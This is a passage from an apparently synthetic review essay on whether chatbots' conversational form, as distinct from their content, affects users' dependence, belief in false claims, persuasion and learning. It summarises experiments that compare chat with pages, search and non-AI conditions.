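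This view is harder to apply to the pupil who learns less from two hundred good answers, because the chatbot has no obvious fault to train away. A developer could train it to refuse some of her questions, but would first need evidence about pupils to decide which ones.

The form and the behaviour may also work together. "You were right to be angry with her" means much more to someone who has just described a quarrel than to someone who finds the sentence in a magazine. In an invented example, researchers measure dependence on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is worse:

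| Wording (all figures invented) | Chat | Page |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 40 | 22 |
| Plain | 25 | 20 |

Flattery adds 15 points in the chat and only 2 on the page. The chat form adds 18 points when the words are flattering and 5 when they are plain. The 13-point difference arises only when flattery and the chat form are combined, so it can't be attributed to either alone. Removing either would eliminate it, and most developers would rather remove the flattery. Critics of the chat form would then have only the 5 points that remain with plain wording, and they would still have to show that this effect exists.

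Training can also add affection to a model's replies, and a company that earns money from attached customers has a reason to do this. The harm would then come from content, and an evaluation of outputs could detect it, but somebody would have to make the company run the test and act on the result.

### Delegation and the calculator

People may lose a skill simply because someone or something else does the work. If so, it hardly matters whether a chatbot, a one-button program or a colleague does it. The nearest precedent is the pocket calculator, which reached classrooms in the 1970s amid warnings that children would be helpless without it.

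Voinea and colleagues summarise four meta-analyses on calculators and other computer use in mathematics lessons, which found largely positive effects, small to moderate in size, and no general loss of skill. Pupils gained most when teachers built lessons around the calculator. Those who practised with one and then sat a test without it gained little, but they didn't do worse than other pupils. This last result is the most important for deskilling, because it gives a reason to doubt that a tool which does the work must destroy the skill.

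Voinea and colleagues, however, think calculators are a poor comparison for language models. They divide a task into inputs, transformation and outputs. Someone splitting a restaurant bill with a calculator still has to decide which numbers to add, know that the next step is division, and judge whether the answer makes sense. The calculator does only the arithmetic. A language model can set up the problem, solve it and explain the result, so a student can hand over the whole task.

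They add that a model's prose looks more finished than a bare number, which tempts students to stop there. The prose is also harder to check, because a model can give a fluent wrong answer to a good question, whereas a calculator is right if the user typed the right sum.

These differences all concern what a language model can do and how its output reads, and none requires a conversation. A word processor with a "write my essay" button would take over the same stages, produce the same polished prose and need the same checking. So although the article criticizes the calculator analogy, it supports the view that capable tools cause deskilling whether or not they have a chat interface. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) also fits that view. It finds, in logs from a mathematics platform, that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they gained.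 An app that solved photographed equations might do the same.

The calculator may not be a reassuring precedent for unsupervised use, because schools went on teaching arithmetic and teachers decided when students could use calculators. Voinea and colleagues also cite four meta-analyses of language models with generally positive results. Lawson and colleagues note that the journal retracted one of these, by Wang and Fan, in April 2026 over discrepancies in the analysis. *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* is a reanalysis that found no evidence of an effect after that adjustment.

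Critics of the chat form can reply that a free-text box makes delegation easier. If people delegate more as a result, the form is partly responsible for how much they delegate, even if the delegation itself causes the harm. Delegation also explains little about attachment. A man who goes over each bad day with a chatbot instead of his brother isn't delegating work in the usual sense.

### Who uses chatbots heavily

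People may turn to chatbots because they are lonely. Heavy users would then be lonelier than light users in surveys, even if chatbots had no effect on anyone.

If lonelier people are more likely to become heavy chatbot users, heavy users can score much higher on loneliness even when chatbots have no effect on it. Suppose that 100 people score 60 on a loneliness scale and another 100 score 40. In the lonelier group, 70 become heavy users, compared with 20 in the other group, and nobody's score changes. Heavy users then average (70 × 60 + 20 × 40) / 90 = 55.6, and light users average (30 × 60 + 80 × 40) / 110 = 45.5. A survey would find a gap of about ten points, which readers could mistake for evidence that chatbots cause loneliness.

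A gap like this doesn't show that chatbots are harmless either. People who are already lonely may choose to use chatbots heavily and become lonelier, just as people in debt may take out expensive loans and fall further into debt. The chat form may also influence that choice, since someone with nobody to talk to at two in the morning can open a chatbot for company but is unlikely to open a spreadsheet for that reason.

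Research on earlier media repeatedly struggled to separate a medium's effects from the traits of the people who used it. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston published a study of hundreds of children and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Children who consumed more of them were more nervous and had worse sleep and eating habits. The dramas may have upset them, or nervous children may have been more drawn to crime dramas. Many parents today would be pleased if their children listened to radio plays, and Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, uses Preston's study to show how quickly alarm about new media becomes dated.

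Orben describes a cycle with four stages. People become alarmed about a new technology, usually on behalf of children. Politicians gain credit by taking the alarm seriously, then pass the problem to scientists. The scientists have little theory from the previous technology to build on, so they start again with crude questions, such as whether the whole technology harms all children. They move on to better questions about particular content and children, but too slowly to guide policy. Then a newer technology arrives and the cycle restarts.

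By Orben's account, evidence did not settle earlier worries about technology. People stopped worrying about radio because they had started worrying about something else. Her history therefore doesn't show that those worries were wrong, or that the alarm about chatbots is. Protzko and Schooler, in *What I Didn't Grow Up With Is Dangerous*, study how personal experience shifts people's ideas of which technologies endanger the young, and explicitly make no claim about whether any of those technologies does harm. Such work is a good reason to give little weight to alarm by itself, but no reason to discount an experiment.

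Orben's criticism of the research is more useful. She objects to treating a technology as a single thing that affects everyone alike, and prefers to ask what activities it allows, so that findings can carry over to the next technology. A study of turn-taking or free-text boxes meets that standard better than a study of "ChatGPT".

### Williams on causes and intentions

In his book *Television*, the Welsh critic Raymond Williams argues against McLuhan that if a medium has the same effect whoever controls or uses it, people can forget ordinary political argument and let the technology run itself. Under McLuhan's theory, the owners of television stations would not be responsible for anything they broadcast.

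In the book's opening chapter, *The Technology and the Society*, Williams (1974) lists nine things that people might mean by saying that television has altered the world, and sorts them into two broad kinds. The first is technological determinism, in which inventions emerge from an internal process of research and then remake society. The second, which he calls "symptomatic technology", is the view that society is changing anyway and a technology merely shows or serves the change. On this view, people without television would have found some other way to be mindlessly entertained.

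People who say that chatbots only reveal an existing epidemic of loneliness treat them as a symptom. Critics who quote Williams against the media ecologists sometimes forget that he rejects this view too. He argues that both views treat the technology as if it had arrived from nowhere. Engineers looked for television with purposes in mind, and inventors had foreseen the system before its crucial parts existed.

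Companies also designed the chatbot with purposes in mind. They decided that it should accept free text, write "I" and remember last week's conversation. A chosen design can still harm people, so this doesn't refute a form effect, but it does mean that a company could change any part of the chat form. Williams also thinks that even a very precise study of effects can be superficial if the researchers haven't asked what kind of cause they are looking for, and whether they mean "a content or ... a form".

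### Results that would separate these views from a form effect

Most of the views so far predict different results from the same experiments:

| Suspected cause | Results that would favour it | Results that would favour a form effect instead |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching method | Changing the method changes learning, but moving the same method and words from chat to page does not | The chat group still learns less with method and words matched |
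| Trainable behaviour | Harm in chats disappears when the flattery and claims of feeling do | Harm remains in plain, accurate chats but not on a page with the same words |
| Delegation | A one-button tool costs people as much skill as a chat, and a chat that gives only hints costs them none | The chat costs more skill than the button, or costs skill even when it gives only hints |
| Self-selection | Heavy users were already worse off, and people assigned to a chat at random do no worse than others | People assigned to a chat at random do worse than people assigned the same help in another form |

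In the last row, random assignment rules out self-selection, but if the comparison group gets no help at all, flattery or delegation could still explain the harm. A result counts as "no worse" only if the study was large enough to rule out a difference that would matter, and twenty pupils in each group is too few for that.

Delegation is the hardest factor to separate from the form, because an experimenter can hide an effect of the form by matching groups on how much they delegate. Suppose people with a button hand over three tasks in ten, people with a chat hand over seven, and each task handed over lowers a person's skill by one point. Button users then lose three points and chat users lose seven. A researcher who compares only people who handed over the same number of tasks will find no difference and conclude that the form is harmless. All the loss in this example came through delegation,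 but chat users lost four of their seven points because the chat led them to delegate more.

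## The same words in a chat and on a page: experiments on belief

Belief is easier to test than delegation, because people can judge an answer that somebody else asked for. An experimenter can show the same text to some people as a web page and to others as a chat, then compare how credible each group finds it. Since the wording is identical, any difference between the groups comes from the form. The drawback is that participants only look at a picture or video of a chat and don't chat themselves.

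### Encyclopedia, typed chat and voice

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments of this kind with 1,222 people. In the first, 556 people saw answers to six general-knowledge questions, such as how many bones the human body has. One group read the answers on what looked like Wikipedia pages, another watched recordings of ChatGPT typing them out, and a third watched videos of an Alexa speaker reading them aloud. For each person, half the answers were accurate and half contained two to four errors. Some errors were contradictions that a careful reader could spot without knowing the subject. For example, the flawed answer about meeting a wolf recommended making loud noises to avoid being noticed. People rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each answer was.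 The second experiment used four questions and 666 people, half of whom saw mock-ups with no brand names.

On average, people rated accurate answers higher than inaccurate ones. This gap, called discernment, was smaller with the voice assistant than with the page in both experiments (p < 0.001 and p = 0.008). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the form had no effect.

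The evidence on typed chat is weaker. In the first experiment, discernment did not differ significantly between the typed chat and the page (p = 0.212). In the second, people discerned significantly less well in the chat (p = 0.029). A modest real effect could produce both results, since it can easily miss significance in one sample of this size and reach it in the next. Anderl and colleagues had also predicted the second result after seeing the pattern in the first experiment. But they state in their abstract that people detected errors better on the page than with either kind of agent, and for typed chat that claim is stronger than one significant result in two experiments supports.

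The result for voice is firmer but harder to interpret. Listeners can't look back at the sentence about loud noises, so speech could weaken their judgement even without conversation. A recording of someone reading the encyclopedia aloud might weaken it just as much, but the experiments didn't include one. Ong's account of speech suggested that a spoken chat would convince people more than a typed one. The first experiment supported this, but the second found no significant difference.

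Brand names made no difference, so the reputations of ChatGPT and Wikipedia probably don't explain the results. This was worth checking because experiments can easily change the label and the layout together. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), for example, one group saw answers correctly labelled as AI-written. Another saw AI-written answers laid out like a Google result and falsely labelled as not from AI. Either the label or the layout could explain a difference between those groups.

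Anderl and colleagues also asked people how much they trusted each kind of source in general. People said they trusted online encyclopedias most, even though they had found specific answers more credible when they came from an agent. People who say they don't trust chatbots may therefore still believe what a chatbot tells them.

These participants all saw someone else's exchange on a topic they had not chosen. Anderl and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger in real use, because the feeling of dealing with an intelligent being may grow with familiarity. It could also be weaker, because a real user puzzled by the wolf advice could ask about it.

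### False health claims in three layouts

The clearest result so far comes from Poland. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) showed 405 people four short health texts as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum thread. The two true claims were that vitamin C does not prevent infections and that soaking the feet in warm water can help bring down a fever. The two false claims were that drinking one's own urine is good for health and that 80% of people with high blood pressure need no medication. After each text, people rated its credibility from 1 to 5.

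| Layout | True claims | False claims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.99 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum thread | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

(The gaps come from unrounded averages.) The form effect of chat compared with the article is −0.08 for true claims, which is well within chance, and +0.38 for false ones, which is not. The form effect on discernment is the difference between these, −0.08 − 0.38 = −0.46. Discernment was 0.99 points among article readers, so the chat form reduced it by nearly half.

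The difference of 0.38 points on a five-point scale is a bit over two fifths of a standard deviation. The true claims did not gain credibility in the chat, and average credibility across all four texts did not differ significantly between the article and the chat. The prediction that people believe statements more in a chat than on a page therefore holds here only for the false statements.

For these texts, content still mattered more than form, contrary to the strong version of McLuhan's view. Within the chat, true claims scored 0.53 points higher than false ones, while the chat format raised the scores of false claims by 0.38 points.

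People found the false claims even more believable in the forum thread, which involved no AI, than in the chat. This is the most awkward result for anyone who wants to blame AI. One reading is that any exchange between two parties makes a false answer sound more acceptable, whoever is answering. The critics' argument would then apply to conversation in general, including health forums that have existed for decades.

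But the forum differed from the article in other ways. The poster's username suggested health expertise, so readers may have taken the poster for a doctor. The thread also had voting buttons, whereas the article had a photograph and sharing buttons. A medical-sounding username could raise belief in bad advice without any conversation. It can't explain the result for the chat, which had no such username, but the missing photograph might. People may have learned to distrust online health articles with stock photographs. If so, the article made readers warier, and the chat did not itself make them more trusting.

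Layout alone can affect how much people agree with a claim. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025), people used one of five versions of the same AI search chat, and those whose version listed its sources in a sidebar came to agree more with the claims they read about. All five versions were chats, so researchers who compare a chat with a page are always comparing one particular design of each.

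Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero used only two false claims, and something peculiar to urine therapy could explain much of the effect. Four fifths of the participants were women, and most came from a university's student volunteer pool. The analysis also left out 49 people who could not name the format they had just seen, so the results describe only readers who noticed whether they were looking at a chat, which people skimming for an answer may not do.

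### A null result with only accurate text

Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023), in *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, found no effect of form. They showed 606 people four short texts, on the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the US Senate, as images of a ChatGPT window, a Wikipedia page or plain text. Ratings of competence and trustworthiness hardly differed between the three layouts, and the median for trustworthiness was 4.25 out of 5 in each.

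This experiment could not measure discernment because all the texts were accurate. The ratings were also so near the top of the scale that a chat had little room to raise them. Anderl and colleagues suggest another explanation for the null result: a still image without any typing makes the conversation less noticeable. That may have contributed, but Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero also used still images and found a clear difference, though only for false claims. For true claims, their result agrees with that of Huschens and colleagues. The lack of false statements therefore explains the null result better than the lack of typing does.

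Half the texts came from Wikipedia and half from ChatGPT, and each text appeared in all three layouts. The layout didn't affect people's ratings, but the wording did, since they found ChatGPT's writing clearer and more engaging.

These results narrow the critics' claim considerably. If chat distorts belief mainly by making false statements more credible, the form makes errors more harmful, but a chatbot that wrote only true statements would do little harm of this kind. An output-level evaluation can detect the errors but not the extra credibility they gain from appearing in a chat. Passing a test also usually means getting most answers right, not all of them, so a chatbot with a 99% pass rate and a million users still writes many false sentences.

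### When conversation makes people more suspicious

Conversation can improve people's judgement when information is withheld. In *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater (2024) asked people to imagine choosing a restaurant whose hygiene grade was missing. In their second experiment, with 905 participants, some saw a listing on the review site Yelp that gave the grade as "Not Reported by Owner". Others heard or read an exchange in which the Google Assistant said the owner had decided not to report it. People who read the chat were less willing to eat there than people who saw the listing, and more likely to remember that the grade was missing.

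The wording differed slightly, and the word "decided" makes the omission sound deliberate. A third experiment, about hiring a dog-walker with no customer reference, used the same sentence in both formats. It found the same kind of scepticism, though the conversation was a voice recording rather than a typed chat.

Gurney and colleagues explain this with an idea from linguistics. In conversation, people assume that the other party is trying to say what is helpful, so they look for a reason when something is held back. Anderl and colleagues similarly assume that people expect a conversation partner to be truthful. People who expect helpfulness and truthfulness could therefore find a false answer more believable and an open refusal more suspicious.

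For chatbot users, the benefit depends on whether they can tell that information is missing. In the experiment, the Google Assistant's reply drew attention to the missing hygiene grade. If a chatbot recommended the restaurant without mentioning hygiene, nothing in its reply would make people suspicious, whereas on a listing they might at least see an empty field.

### Does social presence explain the effect?

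If people treat a chatbot as a conversation partner, social presence is the obvious candidate for the cause. Anderl and colleagues measured it with questions such as how much people felt they were interacting with an intelligent being. On a scale from 1 to 7, the typed chat averaged 3.72 in the first experiment and 3.53 in the second, compared with 2.49 and 2.56 for the encyclopedia. Watching words appear one after another in a chat window thus raised social presence by about a point, without friendly wording or a chance to reply.

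People who reported more social presence also found the information more credible. This fits the theory, but it is only a correlation, because nobody was assigned to feel more or less presence. People who give generous ratings on one scale probably do so on the next. The analysis also explains average credibility, which can rise even if people remain just as good at telling accurate information from inaccurate information. Anderl and colleagues are cautious about this and suggest experiments that would change presence directly, for example by reminding readers that people wrote the encyclopedia or by making the voice more mechanical.

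Users' comments about a friendlier chatbot are consistent with this. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), people got to know a social chatbot called Drew, which gave them some false information. One participant said Drew had seemed credible "probably because he was so pleasant". People described keeping or even gaining trust when Drew corrected the error, but lasting damage when a web page or an expert did. One came to see the earlier friendliness as a cover for lying. The comments were made in hindsight, and pleasant wording is as much content as form, but they suggest that a warm relationship can help or hurt trust in a chatbot, depending on who reveals its mistake.

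Other evidence makes social presence look less important, at least for persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI models argue for political positions in live text chats. In one version, they limited the AI to the message length and writing speed of human debaters. People rated this version 7.5 points more human-like on a 100-point scale, but it changed their opinions by 4.2 percentage points less. If seeming human were the main source of influence, the more human-like version should have changed opinions more.

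### Live conversation against a single message

People can ask follow-up questions in a live chat, unlike in the picture experiments, but the wording is no longer fixed. The largest comparison is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In its three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after an AI tried to change their minds. Most had a conversation with the AI, while some read a 200-word persuasive message written by the same model.

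Conversation moved people's opinions further than the message did, by 2.94 points (41% more) with GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52% more) with GPT-4.5. That works out to about seven points for the message and a little over ten for the conversation.

The comparison mixes the effect of the chat form with the effect of reading different words. Conversations in these experiments lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average, while most people can read 200 words in about a minute. People who chatted saw more arguments, some of them aimed at their own objections, and spent longer thinking about the subject.

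The extra information could explain much of the gap. Across different instructions to the AI, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. If that link is causal, ten to twelve more claims would account for the whole advantage of conversation. The average conversation across all the experiments contained only 5.6 claims, fewer than this would require, but one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 when its instructions emphasised facts, so the average is a poor guide to any particular comparison.

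A much smaller experiment found no advantage for conversation. Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, asked Hebrew speakers five yes-or-no questions about policy, such as whether to tax fatty foods. Fifty people then discussed the questions with a GPT-4 bot on the messaging app Telegram, and another fifty read a paragraph the model had written on each question. The people who chatted changed 19.2% of their answers, and the people who read changed 18.4%.

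The experiment was too small to show clearly that there was no advantage. The 41% advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues found with GPT-4o would have raised 18.4% to about 26%, a difference of 7.5 points. With 250 answers in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about seven points either way, even on the generous assumption that one person's five answers are independent. The observed difference of 0.8 points is therefore just about compatible with an advantage that large.

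### Matching the message to the person

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) compared a conversation with a more closely matched single message. Participants each described a conspiracy theory they believed and gave their reasons. GPT-5.2 then argued against the theory in a live dialogue with 336 people, and wrote another 364 people one message each, tailored to what they had written. A control group of 203 chatted with an AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs.

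Belief in the theory fell by 14.6 points out of 100 after the dialogue, 11.8 after the single message and 1.4 in the control group. Relative to the control group, the single message had about 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%. The difference between the dialogue and the message was not statistically significant (p = 0.081).

Some of the dialogue's remaining advantage may come from people dropping out of the study. About 5% of the dialogue group left before the final rating, compared with less than 1% of the message group. If those who left were most irritated by an AI arguing with them, the dialogue looks more persuasive than it was. When Costello and colleagues counted everyone who left as unmoved, the dialogue's lead shrank from about 2.8 points to 2.2.

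The single message was also somewhat like a chat, since people typed their reasons and got a reply that addressed them, as in one turn of a conversation. The experiment therefore shows that the later turns added little, but it does not compare a chat with a page written for general readers. Much of what a chatbot adds may come in that first tailored reply.

In a separate experiment with 1,290 people, Costello and colleagues kept the dialogue and changed what the AI wrote. A friendly exchange in which the AI was told to persuade without facts or reasoning lowered belief by only 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 when it could use them. Presenting the exchange as a debate or halving the AI's word count did not detectably weaken the effect, although the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points.

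The results of limiting the AI's speed in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues fit this account. The restricted AI had almost as many turns as the unrestricted one (6.4 against 6.5), but it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it was less persuasive. The small difference in turns can't explain the drop in persuasion, but the slower replies might explain some of it.

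*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies comparing AI persuaders with human ones. The gap between them did not differ significantly between interactive and one-shot formats. The gap would also stay the same if conversation made both equally more persuasive, so this result doesn't rule out an effect of conversation.

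Live conversation, then, probably persuades somewhat better than a single message, and extra or better-aimed information could account for most of the advantage. This persuasion is not obviously harmful, since in the conspiracy experiments it moved people away from theories that the evidence mostly contradicts. The worry is whether people can tell when information is false, and one result from the live experiments is discouraging. In the 2026 study, the share of false information from the AI or human persuader had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Nobody read the same claims on a page, though, so the result may not be specific to chat and people may respond this way to any confident stranger.

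A better test would pair people with similar views and objections. One person in each pair would have a live conversation, and the other would read the transcript as a page, so both would see the same claims in the same order.

### What one session leaves out

All these experiments measured what people believed within minutes of seeing a text, and a few checked again later. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinion remained after a month. In the 2026 study, only 14% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. These figures describe how long one opinion lasts, but a single session is too short for a habit, such as opening a second source, to form or fade.

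The only evidence here on whether people check what they are told is incidental. In their first experiment, Anderl and colleagues excluded 44 of 600 people for looking up the answers online, and the share excluded did not differ significantly between the page, the chat and the voice assistant. That counts slightly against the prediction that people check less after a chat. But people paid to finish a survey have much less reason to check figures about the Titanic than a parent has to check advice about a child's new medicine.

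Repeated use could also strengthen or weaken the effect, since regular users may forget that answers need checking, or may catch a few bad ones and grow wary. Among those who saw the ChatGPT version in the Polish experiment, heavier users of language models rated the false claims no higher than lighter users did (a correlation of −0.06). This gives no sign that use worsens judgement, but participants had chosen how much to use chatbots, and sceptics may have used them less.

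To observe a habit, researchers would have to assign people to a chat or a page for several weeks and record how often they open another source. Participants would have to ask their own questions, as they already do in experiments comparing what people learn from chatbots and from web links. Researchers could plant occasional errors, some trivial and some important, and see whether people check more when a mistake would matter more. A final round in which everyone used the same unfamiliar tool would show whether the chat group had kept its habit.

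## What people learn, and what they can still do alone

A habit of checking sources takes weeks to form, but researchers can teach people something and test them without help within an hour. They have run many such experiments since ChatGPT appeared. Few of these include a group that reads the chatbot's words on a page, so the evidence on the effect of the chat form itself is indirect. It comes from comparing chatbots with search engines, chatbots that give answers with chatbots that give hints, and people's skills before and after they used AI that doesn't converse.

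### Chat against web search

*Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), by the marketing professors Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, reports the largest set of experiments, seven with 10,462 people. Typically, people spent as long as they liked learning about a topic, either from ChatGPT or by following links from a Google search, and then wrote advice on it for a friend. In the first experiment, 1,104 people learned how to plant a vegetable garden.

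People who learned about a topic from a language model spent less time learning, and less time writing advice on it, than people who used web search, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*. They said they had learned fewer new things and felt that the advice was less their own, and their texts were shorter and more alike. The researchers, Melumad and Yun, then showed some of the advice to 1,501 other people who didn't know how the writers had learned about the topic. These readers found the language-model group's advice less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025). They were also less willing to follow it.

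"Shallower knowledge" here means thinner advice and a feeling of having learned less, not a lower exam mark. Someone might know a lot about tomatoes but write only three lines because the pay is the same either way. People are also poor judges of their own learning. In the experiment described in *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more mental engagement than students using traditional methods, but did worse on the test. The blind ratings are better evidence because the readers judged what the writers had produced.

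Melumad and Yun wanted to rule out the possibility that ChatGPT had simply shown people less varied information than Google did. They had 1,979 people type a single query and then gave everyone the same facts, either as a series of linked websites or as one summary in ChatGPT's style. In another experiment, everyone used Google to learn about healthier living, but some people got the ordinary links and others got AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary. In *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, Melumad explains that the people who read a summary ended up with shallower knowledge in both experiments.

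These two experiments strengthen the case against language models, as intended, but weaken the case against the chat form. A single query doesn't allow a conversation, and AI Overview is a block of text on a search page. In Clark's terms, something that isn't a chat replaced ChatGPT and had the same kind of effect. Melumad and Yun blame the summary, because it spares people the work of finding sources and putting them together. By that reasoning, an encyclopaedia article could have the same drawback, since its writer has also done that work for the reader.

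Conversation might still add to the loss or reduce it. Testing this would require giving people the same summary with and without the chance to ask follow-up questions. Controlling the time people spend would also help, because link users spent longer on the topic, and that alone might explain why they had more to say.

In another experiment, Melumad and Yun gave people a version of ChatGPT that displayed live web links beside its summaries. Melumad writes that once people had the summary, they had little motivation to open the sources, and that their knowledge was still shallower than that of people who used ordinary Google. A grader that rewards a chatbot for citing sources would give credit for those links whether or not anyone clicked on them.

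### Studies that agree and studies that differ

In *Cognitive ease at a cost*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) compared students' use of language models and search engines for scientific inquiry. They found that language models reduced both mental effort and the depth of the students' inquiry.

Ma, Yue and Li (2026), in *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, randomly assigned 96 students to look things up with generative AI only, a search engine only or both, with 32 students in each group, and tracked their eyes as they worked. The AI-only group finished fastest and trusted its results most, but looked less at evidence about sources and made fewer attempts to cross-check. The group with both tools had the highest rate of attempted cross-checking, at 78%, and scored highest on a similar new task.

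Part of the first result follows almost automatically from the setup, since a student with only a chatbot has little to check it against. The second result is more interesting, because adding AI to a search engine did not stop students from checking. But Ma and colleagues had told everyone to verify their answers, an instruction few people get at home. The students also kept their tools during the final task, so the scores don't show what they could do alone.

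Some results favour AI. In *In Situ Analysis of Electrodermal Activity from Students*, students did better on a quiz when they learned from a language model than when they learned from curated text. This is closer to a comparison of chat and page than Melumad and Yun's experiments, although the wording also differed between the two. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, pooled twelve studies of language models as personalised learning aids, with 955 participants. Knowledge scores rose by 0.53 standard deviations on average. However, the results varied so much that the effect in a new setting could plausibly lie anywhere from a fall of 0.81 to a rise of 1.88, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

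### A chatbot that answers and a chatbot that tutors

Such variation makes sense if the outcome depends on what the chatbot does. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* by keeping the chat format and changing how the chatbot behaved. Nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practised mathematics with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, with a tutor version programmed to give hints without directly revealing the answer, or with no AI. Afterwards, everyone took a test without AI.

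KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that, during practice, pupils with the plain chatbot solved 48% more problems correctly than pupils without AI, and pupils with the tutor version solved 127% more. On the test, the plain-chatbot group scored 17% worse than the group without AI. Pupils with the tutor version largely avoided that loss, but they had no advantage comparable to the one they had shown in practice. A school that judged either chatbot by practice scores would therefore have badly misjudged it.

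Both groups used a chat, so the difference between their results comes from what the chatbots said rather than from the chat form. That difference accounts for most of the harm from the plain chatbot. The obvious cause is that it gave away answers, but GPT-4 could also make mistakes in mathematics, and some pupils may have practised wrong methods.

Bastani and colleagues did not give any group a printed answer key, so their results cannot show how much of the plain chatbot's harm, if any, came from the chat form.

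Output tests could do better here than critics suggest. A grader with the rule "do not reveal the final answer" would easily distinguish the tutor from the plain chatbot, but one that rewarded complete, correct solutions would score the plain chatbot higher.

AI can also give hints without a conversation. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly gave 274 people hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints, in one of four areas of mathematics. Only the ChatGPT hints led to significantly more learning than no hints, although the two sets of hints did not differ significantly. Prewritten AI help can evidently teach, so turn-taking is not essential to the benefit either.

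### Programmers learning a new library

Adults also learn at work, often while trying to finish a task. Shen and Tamkin (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026) asked 52 experienced Python users to complete two tasks with Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used. Half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write the whole solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

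The AI group averaged 4.15 points less on the 27-point quiz, a fairly large difference of 0.738 standard deviations (Cohen's d; p = 0.010), and was not significantly faster. The gap was biggest on questions about finding and fixing errors (debugging). Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which Shen and Tamkin think is why they learned more.

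Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then handed over everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
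| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The people who kept asking for fixes sent between 5 and 15 messages and scored lowest of all, so more conversation didn't mean more learning. The last group looked nearly the same as the first until its members asked how the code worked, and the two groups' average scores are 47 points apart. But a group of two people is very small, and everyone chose their own way of working, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious and might have learned more with any tool.

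The chat form may even protect learning. Some people spent several minutes on a single question, rereading the instructions and rewriting what they had typed. Shen and Tamkin suspect that this effort helped them understand the task. They expect a greater loss of learning with autocomplete or agents, which can write code without a carefully composed question. They did not test that prediction, but if they are right, the usual complaint that chat demands too little of people applies more strongly to newer tools.

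Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, objects to people treating the experiment as proof that AI makes its users slower and dumber. The experiment doesn't show that they were slower. It also covered only an hour with one unfamiliar library, so it doesn't show what a programmer will know after a year, when she may have learned the important parts through repeated use.

### Giving up sooner

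People may also do worse alone because they stop trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments on this with American adults. Some people practised with a GPT-5 assistant in a sidebar, and others practised without it. The assistant already had the solution to each problem, so people could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. People could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor a wrong answer affected their pay.

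| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: after AI / without AI | Skipped: after AI / without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved version | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

All three differences in problems solved are statistically significant. The difference in skipping is not significant in the second experiment (p = 0.239).

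The first experiment had a serious flaw. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but the assistant could solve those problems for people who knew no fractions. This excluded about a quarter of the group without AI and only 3% of the AI group, so weaker people stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, they screened everyone with a short test before the AI appeared. The loss shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, which is probably the better estimate for fractions.

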